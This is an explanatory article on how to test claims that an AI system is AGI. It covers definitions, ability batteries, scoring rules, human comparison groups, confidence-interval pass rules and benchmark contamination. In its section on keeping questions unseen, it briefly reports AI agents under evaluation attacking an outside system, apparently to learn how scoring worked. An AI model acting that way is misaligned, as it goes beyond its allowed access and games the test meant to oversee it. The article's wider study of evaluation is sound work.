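# How to test a claim that an AI system has reached general intelligence

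## What a claim of general intelligence asserts and what could refute it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of mental work that people can, unlike a chess program, which does only one kind. Researchers have used the term for about two decades without agreeing on what to measure or which humans to measure against. The disagreement became pressing in September 2026, when senior figures at OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived or was arriving, and pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. An arrival claim is a statement that a named system is already AGI. Anyone judging one needs to know what observation would show it to be wrong.

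### The statements of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there". *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (Live Science) reports a weaker claim from the same day, that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about now, and that "it might be about this model". No test run in 2026 could contradict this weaker claim, because it predicts what future observers will conclude.

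Brockman was even looser about the definition. According to Siegler, a technology writer, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is a different standard. In these accounts, Brockman doesn't name a test that would determine whether a system meets either definition.

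On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." The rest of his post was about the 100,000-plus Nvidia chips behind Astra and another 400,000 to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, which is a reason to give his word little weight as evidence, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

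In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, and defined it as an AI able to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post did not mention that benchmark. The benchmark was modest. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, a briefly viral app would have met it, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

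The test most often cited in Astra's favour is ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize. It consists of small, unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", but it does not specify which skills, how many, or what result would lead it to call Astra AGI.

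Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" in what amounted to "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (both quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester). Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, reports his estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. But Marcus had also helped develop a separate published definition. Forrester complains that he moved from that definition to the ten criteria, several of which it thinks describe superintelligence. This leaves some doubt about whether the earlier definition or the ten criteria should decide if a system has reached general intelligence.

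### How a model takes a test

The same model received both ARC Prize scores, and explaining how requires a few terms. A model such as Astra consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer trains the model before release. The weights of most deployed systems then stay fixed during use, so anything the model picks up during use has to be kept in its input. The context window is the maximum length of that input. The model loses access to anything outside the window unless other software puts it back.

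That software is part of the harness, which surrounds the model and determines its tools, what it keeps between steps and how it handles a long context. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. If the tasks are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, so some benchmarks have a private set of unpublished items that only a few trusted parties see. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest in which 1,455 teams competed on an earlier benchmark of the series, and the best reached 24% on the private set. Astra's two scores come from a semi-private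 set, whose items are also unpublished but pass through the model provider's servers during testing.

Any score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate. A confidence interval is a range that shows how rough the estimate is. It is calculated with a method whose ranges contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. A system that solves 80 of 100 tasks has a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, so if the pass mark is 85%, the result doesn't settle whether the system's true success rate meets it.

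### Why only a claim under a fixed definition can fail

A definition is a decision about how to use a word. ARC Prize uses "AGI" to mean efficient skill acquisition, and in March Huang used it to mean software that can found a company. No experiment could show either definition to be false, because neither is a claim about the world. People can still object that a definition is vague, useless, or far from what the term has historically meant.

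Once a definition is fixed, "Astra is AGI" becomes a factual claim that can be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. To test the claim under the Charter's wording, a tester could draw a sample of paid work, weighted by economic value, give the same assignments to Astra and to people who do them for a living, and have graders compare the products without knowing who made which. If Astra lost on more than half of the sampled value, by a margin larger than the uncertainty, the claim would be false under that definition. OpenAI published no test of this kind with the launch, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of the company's own economic-work benchmarks was absent.

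Huang's March definition, "able to create a $1 billion company", needs more revision. It sets no deadline, so the absence of such a company can never refute a claim that a system meets it. Specifying a number of attempts, a starting budget and a date would make the claim refutable.

The verdict on a claim of general intelligence depends on details like these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) treats definitions of AGI as stipulations with hidden parameters. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The paper tests one stylised claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The same body of evidence led to different verdicts. The claim was certified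 under one family but not under three others, and the result under the economic family was indeterminate for lack of evidence about labour. A single author did all the scoring, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are not evidence about Astra.

Forrester concluded that Astra qualifies as AGI under criteria that the firm says it wrote down in August 2025. The first of its stages of AGI requires effective action only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Many readers will object to calling that general, which is a disagreement about what the word means. Whether Astra meets the criteria is a question of fact, and Forrester's answer is open to challenge. The stage also requires executing interrelated tasks over days, and the firm's published scoring covers tool-building, self-learning and collaboration but not that requirement.

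### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of testing on the point that no number of observed instances can prove a general statement, but a single contrary instance contradicts it. A claim that an AI system has reached general intelligence is a general statement, since it covers a long and mostly unwritten list of things the system can do.

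If every AGI would pass a certain test, passing is a necessary condition of being AGI, and a system's failure refutes the claim that it is AGI. If the system passes, the claim survives. Popper called such a claim corroborated, meaning only that it had withstood a serious attempt to refute it. A pass would prove the claim only if passing were a sufficient condition, one that nothing but an AGI meets, and hardly anyone in this dispute believes that a benchmark supplies one. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, grant that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark performance, but deny that strong performance implies general intelligence.

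ARC Prize takes the same position. It believes that a future AGI "should be able to solve" ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, which is a necessary condition, and it said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. ARC Prize did not say what score counts as solving the benchmark, so it is unclear whether Astra's 62.7% in that harness refutes the claim that AGI has arrived. The score would refute the claim if ARC Prize had set the threshold at 90% beforehand, but not if it had chosen 60%.

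Refuting a claim is also harder in practice than in logic. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the apparatus. Here the apparatus includes the harness. A believer can say that the Standard harness deprived Astra of its working memory, and a doubter can say that the Provider Adapter harness did part of the work. Both replies are plausible, so the two sides can't settle the dispute unless they agreed in advance which harness counts.

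A refutation is weaker when it relies on more assumptions to connect the observation to the system. Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which should rise by about a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Astra barely moved them. That could mean Astra is not AGI, but it could equally mean that investors have misjudged the system or that a real AGI will take years to affect growth.

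Passing tests cannot prove a claim of general intelligence, as a simpler claim shows. Suppose a developer says that a program can multiply any two whole numbers. A tester tries 1,000 pairs of numbers below 10,000, and every answer is right. A program that merely stored those 1,000 answers would have done equally well and would fail on the next pair. Such a program exists for any finite test. If the tester drew the pairs at random and kept them secret, storage is no longer a plausible explanation, and the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.3%. That still allows about 300,000 wrong answers among the 100 million possible pairs, and the limit doesn't apply to larger numbers. A claim of AGI is harder to test because nobody has a list of everything people can do from which to draw a sample.

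A pass can still be strong evidence for the claim. The more likely the system would be to fail if the claim were false, the more a pass supports it. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has reached general intelligence. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
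|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| New, secret questions | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

The published questions hardly move the judge, since a system that had seen the answers would pass too. (Popper himself refused to attach probabilities to theories, but his demand for severe tests rests on the same comparison.)

The 5% is the least reliable figure in the table because "the claim is false" covers many different systems, including one that excels at unfamiliar games but retains nothing from one day to the next. Such a system would pass a games test about as often as a true AGI, so a pass is almost no evidence against that possibility. A battery of tests therefore needs a separate test for each way a system might fall short.

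A serious objection is that nobody demands such proof from people. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. According to Johnson's University of California article, they reject a single decisive test and instead weigh increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary science, much as we judge one another. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because we know how human abilities go together. When a person passes a hard exam, we can therefore infer much that the exam didn't test, such as that she will remember tomorrow what she learned today. We lack that background knowledge for AI systems, so their abilities have to be tested one by one.

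Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they demand falsifiability from the sceptics. Hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", they write, amount to dogma. A sceptic who says that Astra is not AGI should say in advance what result would count as AGI. ARC Prize offers a decent example of reporting a result that went against its own prediction. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it hypothesised that AI would continue to need more moves than people to solve a new game. It then reported that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

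### The steps of a fair test

1. Choose a definition, a human comparison group and a pass rule that turns the results into "met", "not met" or "undecided".
2. Keep the test questions unseen, so that stored answers cannot explain a high score.
3. Test how efficiently the system learns unfamiliar games, and compare it with people who meet the same games for the first time.
4. Have a party without a stake in the outcome obtain the result again.
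5. Test whether the system acquires new skills in use, without another training run by the developer.
6. Test whether it still has new information after a delay, in a new session.
7. Measure how long a task it can complete, in skilled-human working time, and report the uncertainty with the figure.
8. Publish all these choices before anyone knows the results. On the calendar this step precedes the first test run; it comes last here because there is nothing to register until the other choices exist.

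## Choosing a definition, a comparison group and a pass rule

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". That wording gives a tester little to measure. Later definitions give more, and differ mainly in what they require of a system: performing tasks well, doing paid work, having the whole range of human mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. Some researchers deny that a yes-or-no verdict is possible.

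### What each definition asks a tester to measure

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades a system on how well it performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Level 2, "Competent AGI", requires a system to do at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) puts level 4 at the 99th percentile and level 5 above every human. Morris and colleagues regard Competent AGI as the best match for most earlier definitions, and in September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its competitors at level 1.

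Testing for Competent AGI would require a long list of tasks, scores on each task from people who have the relevant skill, and a decision about how many tasks count as "most". The scheme doesn't supply these. As Aguilera Briones points out, it describes what a future benchmark would have to look like.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which a tester could measure with the blind comparison of paid assignments described earlier. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares a model's work with that of professionals, but TechRepublic found no published GDPval result for Astra. Morris and colleagues think the Charter's bar corresponds to their level 4, well above Competent AGI. They also object that some mental abilities have no clear market value, and that legal or social reasons may keep a capable system from ever doing a job. Aguilera Briones adds that a system can displace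 a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mental abilities. Both points suggest measuring the quality of the work under fixed conditions rather than using employment figures.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test, which gives an AI $100,000 and checks whether it makes $1 million within several months. Unlike Huang's test of building a billion-dollar company, this one has a budget and a rough deadline, so a system can fail it, but a pass would show only that the system can make money.

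A third definition covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Testing this requires measuring each major mental ability separately, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues have designed a test that does so.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A tester therefore needs unfamiliar tasks and a measure of how much experience the system uses to learn them, compared with the same measure for people who are also new to the tasks. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC-AGI-3 games isolate abstract reasoning and require abilities that an agent needs for real-world tasks,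 such as planning and adapting to something new. Aguilera Briones raises the concern that any such benchmark may measure only an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Other researchers reject the question. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against making AGI the field's single goal. The strongest version of this view, as Aguilera Briones summarises it, is that "intelligence" is partly a term of approval, and that people who disagree about AGI really disagree about which capacities are worth building, which more data wouldn't settle.

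Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a related conclusion mathematically. He treats "this system is AGI" as a statement about a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and a budget of computing, time and tools. The statement is undefined until all of these are specified, and even then a small change to them can reverse the verdict. If the bar is success on 95% of tasks and a system manages 95.5%, shifting 1% of the weight onto tasks it always fails lowers its rate to about 94.5%, so it no longer passes. This is a good argument for publishing the task list and the weights, but a weaker one for giving up on verdicts, because a tester who has fixed all of these things has a well-defined question. Anyone who still prefers no verdict can publish only the results for each ability.

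### The ten-ability battery

The cognitive profile has the most fully developed scoring scheme of these definitions. Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models on it.

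| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating current information | 2 | 4 |
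| Long-term memory storage | Taking in new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning it earned no credit on tasks such as recalling a story after a delay or sticking to a user's correction over time. But it got full marks in mathematics, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

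These results are from 2025. In August 2026 the battery's website still showed Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra appears to have no published score. It is therefore unknown whether Astra meets this definition, and assuming that it shares GPT-5's zero would be a guess.

The battery specifies abilities and sample tasks but no fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available at the time. This makes it hard to game by training on the questions, but two careful testers could give the same system different scores. It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's working memory, but a model may have the digits in its input.

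Google DeepMind published a rival list by Burnell and colleagues in March 2026, also with ten faculties. It lists attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions and social cognition separately. It has no separate entry for mathematics, and it treats speed as something to measure alongside the faculties, since speed depends partly on hardware. A system could therefore do well on one list and badly on the other. Burnell and colleagues scored only hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties, including learning and social cognition, did not yet exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public Google contest to build the missing tests.

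### Turning ten scores into a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten scores and say that 100% signifies AGI. At that threshold the averaging method makes no difference, because ten scores can average 100% only if each is 100%. The method matters if someone sets a lower bar or takes GPT-5's 57% to mean that it was more than halfway to AGI. One reason to set a lower bar is that a typical educated adult presumably wouldn't get everything right either, but a system with no long-term memory storage at all can average 90%.

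The case for averaging is partly statistical. An average uses all the data and reflects progress in any ability, and measurement errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a system's true score is 90% on all ten abilities and each test has a typical error of 5 points. The average will nearly always be within about 3 points of 90%, but the lowest of the ten scores will be around 82% because of measurement error alone. If the rule requires a measured score of at least 90% on every ability, this system has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

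Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging rests on a false assumption, namely that strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe gap drags down the rest. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the formula is

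*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, which is zero if any score is zero. As *p* goes far below zero, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point higher than the battery's own figure.)

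Fourati's formula breaks down when a score is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the true value is 0. The 16% depends on the replacement value, and one thousandth would have given about 31%. The coherence score of 24% changes less, and would be about 22% with a true zero. His outside evidence for that score is weak. He notes that it is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, but there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree.

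A stricter rule requires the system to pass on every ability. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in any one of the ten faculties clearly doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and suggests scoring each family of abilities by the system's worst result over several test batteries, with a separate threshold for each family. An advantage of requiring every ability is that a single clear failure refutes the claim.

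The problem with this rule is that the result depends on which abilities are listed. A deaf person may score zero on auditory processing, and both the minimum and the geometric mean would then make their overall score zero. Deaf people have general intelligence, so auditory processing isn't necessary for it. Anyone who adopts this rule has to defend each ability on the list as necessary.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for a different reason. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of biology, which uses it to describe a species as a set of traits that some mechanism, such as reproduction, keeps together. In his account, general intelligence is a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under stress and over time. Some abilities matter more to that stability than others. Memory matters more than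 speed, for example, because a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, while a slow one can still learn and reason.

Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability tracks overall intelligence in people. In his illustrative set, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, long-term memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Applied to GPT-5, these weights produce 64%, which is higher than the equal-weight score. This is awkward for Reynolds, whose argument began with how serious it is for a system to have no memory. He calls the weights provisional and wants them published next to the equal-weight score. But a threshold can express the idea that a system without memory isn't generally intelligent, which no set of modest weights can do. His other objection, to testing only once, is stronger. If a system scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar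 problems tomorrow, the first figure is a poor description of what it can do.

The table shows the result of each rule for GPT-5's scores, and for the same scores with long-term memory storage raised from 0 to 5. All figures except the 24% are calculated from the published profile.

| Rule | GPT-5 as scored | With memory storage at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 62% |
| Average with Reynolds's weights | 64% | 67% |
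| Fourati's coherence score | 24% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 57% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% (speed) |

The same improvement adds 5 points under one rule and 57 under another. A headline such as "AGI score doubles in a year" could therefore reflect a partial improvement in one weak ability or a broad advance, and a reader couldn't tell which without the ten separate scores. It makes sense to track progress with an average, but to judge the claim by whether the system meets a threshold on each necessary ability.

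### Which humans

Majumdar notes that people vary in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone picks a comparison group. The following invented figures show how much the choice matters. A system scores 70 out of 100 on a reasoning test. Adults average 50, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Comparison group | Their score | Does 70 reach it? |
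|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 50 | Yes |
| Median adult with upper secondary education | 55 | Yes |
| Median expert | 75 | No |
| Best of 100 adults | about 88 | No |
| Best of 1,000 adults | about 99 | No |

The last two rows differ only in how many people took the test. "Better than the best human" gets harder to meet as more people are recruited, because the highest score tends to rise. Burnell and colleagues mention the highest score in the sample as a possible standard, but note that its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Even so, one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires an AI to beat "the smartest humans" at all cognitive skills.

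The comparison group is harder to choose for specialised skills. Fewer than one adult in a thousand can read Finnish, so a system with a beginner's grasp of the language would be above the 99th percentile of all adults but near the bottom among those who read it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with people who have the relevant skill. But someone who is average among skilled surgeons is not also average among skilled lawyers and skilled programmers. A system that reached the median of every skilled group would therefore be doing something no person has ever done, even though Morris and colleagues label this level only "Competent". Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule out combining many people's skills in this way, and require only the abilities that individual well-educated people often have.

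Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They suggest three levels. A system below the sample's median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

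Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. In reality, people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but even if the correlation between every pair of faculties were 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. The rule would therefore fail most of the people whose scores set the medians. Assuming the same correlation, a tester who wants half the sample to pass on all ten faculties would have to set the bar at around the 14th percentile of each.

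The conditions have to match too. Burnell and colleagues want people to get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people outside the company may be unable to separate the model from its harness. But a tool can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz taken with web search available tests searching, for both people and machines.

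### One claim, one comparison group, different verdicts

Definitions that use the same comparison group can still lead to different verdicts. In an exercise by Aguilera Briones, a claim about outperforming a well-educated adult passed under only one of five families of definitions, the performance family, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. The claim failed under the human-profile family, which also uses the well-educated adult as its comparison group. The performance family requires a system to beat that adult on a selection of tasks, while the human-profile family requires it to equal the adult across the whole profile, which a zero for memory rules out.

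The performance family certified the claim, but Aguilera Briones represents that family with an archetype he put together from popular arguments. He classifies Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" separately, as a map of levels, and its result was "Emerging". No named researcher's definition therefore passed the claim.

His method, which he calls DAF-AGI, also rates the definitions themselves as low, partial or high on five criteria:

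- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it says what role autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison
- whether the rule stays the same over time

The performance family was the only one under which the claim passed, but on these ratings it was the least suited to judging the claim, with four lows and a partial. The human-profile and skill-acquisition families did best, with three highs and two partials each.

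Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody knows whether other raters would agree, because one person did all the scoring. This matters a good deal for the ratings, which are judgement calls, but less for the split verdict, since anyone can look up the published scores and see that a profile containing a zero isn't parity. The skill-acquisition verdict, which relied on the 24% from the 2025 contest, is the most out of date.

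He also records who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict and who has the power to announce it. An organisation with a financial stake in the verdict is a poor choice to apply even a good pass rule. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its partner and investor, illustrates the problem. Public reports indicate that under the 2019 terms OpenAI itself made the first determination of whether it had reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on the answer. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had. By April 2026 they had amended the agreement again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents don't give their reasons.

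### A pass rule written out

The short rule below uses the ten faculties and the human sample from Burnell and colleagues, and adds a third outcome for results too uncertain to count as a pass or a fail.

1. **Met:** on all ten faculties, the system's whole 95% confidence interval lies above the human median.
2. **Not met:** on at least one faculty, the whole interval lies below the human median.
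3. **Undecided:** anything else.

Suppose the human median is known to be exactly 75% on every faculty. A system scores 90% on nine faculties and 80% on the tenth, with 100 questions for each. The interval around 80% is again about 71% to 87%, which includes 75%, so the result is "undecided" even though the system beat the human median on every faculty. With 300 questions per faculty and the same scores, the interval around 80% runs from just over 75% to about 84%, and the result becomes "met". The tester therefore needs about 3,000 questions in all to give a clear answer about a system this far above the median.

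The rule as written produces too many false "not met" results. A system that exactly equals the human median on all ten faculties has a 2.5% chance of being wrongly judged below it on any one of them, which gives a 22% chance of a false "not met" overall if the errors are independent. Using a wider, 99.5% interval for the "not met" condition reduces that chance to about 2.5%. The "met" condition doesn't need this correction, because a system that is really below the median on one faculty would have to pass on that faculty by luck, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%.

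## Keeping the test questions unseen

A pass rule is reliable only if the system has not seen the questions before. In the last example, a system met the standard by correctly answering 80% of 300 questions, against a human median of 75%. Suppose a weaker system can answer only 70% of new questions of this kind, but 100 of the 300 were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will also get about 140 of the other 200 right, for a total of about 240, or 80%. It would then pass despite being below the human median. The confidence interval does not account for this error, since it covers only the chance variation in which questions the tester chose.

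### How a score stops measuring generality

Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. The 100 questions above are exact copies, so a system can answer them from memory. As a deliberately extreme case, ARC Prize built a program, released with ARC-AGI-3, that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves but cannot work out a game it has no recording for.

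A near copy is the same problem in a different form, such as a word problem with new names and numbers, or a grid puzzle turned on its side. A developer who searches the training data for matching text will find exact copies but miss near copies. To check whether near copies raised the score, testers can rewrite the questions without making them harder for people. If the score falls from 90% to 60%, much of the 90% depended on the original wording.

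The third route, which ARC Prize describes in its benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), does not require a leak. A developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks like those in the test, keeps the solutions that an automatic checker accepts, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. This loop can produce millions of tasks. Each private item then resembles many tasks the model has practised, even though nobody at the company has seen the private items.

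Developers can be open about practicing on synthetic puzzles. The team that won the 2025 ARC contest used them heavily, Chollet and colleagues report, and the prize rules require winners to publish their code. With a closed commercial model, outsiders have to take the developer's word for what went into training.

A claim of general intelligence is about unfamiliar tasks, so if a system passes after practising on a million similar puzzles, the pass is mostly evidence about that kind of puzzle. This holds even though practice builds real skill, as it does for students, who are allowed to work through past papers. In the earlier table of invented figures, a pass on new secret questions raised the judge's belief in the claim from 20% to 83%, assuming that a system without general intelligence would pass only 5% of the time. If practice on similar questions raises that 5% to 50%, the same pass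 raises the judge's belief only to 32%.

### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The best-known evidence that this has happened comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that ARC Prize tested on its older grid puzzles. People see these puzzles as coloured squares, while a language model receives rows of numbers from 0 to 9. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or specify which colour each number stood for. Yet the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. Assigning the ten colours to the numbers at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

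The line is good evidence that the format was familiar. Gemini's training data very probably contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the puzzles from the arrangement of numbers alone. This is unsurprising, because the first public tasks have been online since 2019, and ARC Prize publishes them partly so that test-takers can learn the format. In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on the public training set. In the same statement, which the software developer Willison (2024) reproduced, he called the model's 75.7% score on the semi-private set a breakthrough.

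The line doesn't show that Gemini had memorised any answers. Every ARC task has its own rule, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help to find it. Chollet and colleagues assert that models are now overfitting to the two older benchmarks, but they can't determine whether this is accidental or intentional, or how much it raises scores.

A tester could estimate part of the effect by randomly renumbering the colours in each puzzle, so that every 3 becomes a 7, for example. The underlying rule stays the same, so a sharp fall in the score would mean that the model had relied on the familiar numbering. An unchanged score would rule that out, but the model could still have practised on similar puzzles.

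### Defences against leaks and lookalikes

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games show what the test is like. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set by connecting to the provider's servers through an API, and keeps the fully private set for its contest.

The best-protected games are of little use for judging a claim that an AI system has reached general intelligence. To run a commercial model on them without exposing them, the tester would need a copy of the model's weights, which companies rarely share for their flagship models. Models such as Astra therefore have to be tested on the semi-private set.

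ARC Prize requires every provider whose model it tests to accept a zero-data-retention agreement, which bars the provider from keeping the test data. It also leaves web search switched off, because a search query could carry a test item onto the web. ARC Prize has to rely on the providers' promises because it doesn't control their servers, and it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Exposure also grows with each run. ARC Prize published 12 semi-private scores for Astra, covering six reasoning settings in each of two harnesses. If every run used all 55 games, OpenAI's servers handled 660 game sessions for this one model.

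An agreement with the provider also doesn't stop the system under test from looking for the answers itself. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation attacked an outside system, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

After the Gemini result, ARC Prize concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from the public ones, so that practice on public material helps less. The private ARC-AGI-3 games cover a wider range of game mechanics and share few of them with the public games. As a rule of thumb, the designers consider two games probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

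A trial before launch suggests why the difference matters. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize tested them on other public games that the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one unseen game, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another unseen game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

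But all the games share one format, a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours and at most seven kinds of action. A developer could generate thousands of varied games in that format and happen to cover the private mechanics. In its post on Astra, ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on such games. Its policy has one safeguard, which is to accept commercial APIs only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers push a company towards general ability. That theory is plausible, but these companies also have the most to gain from a record score.

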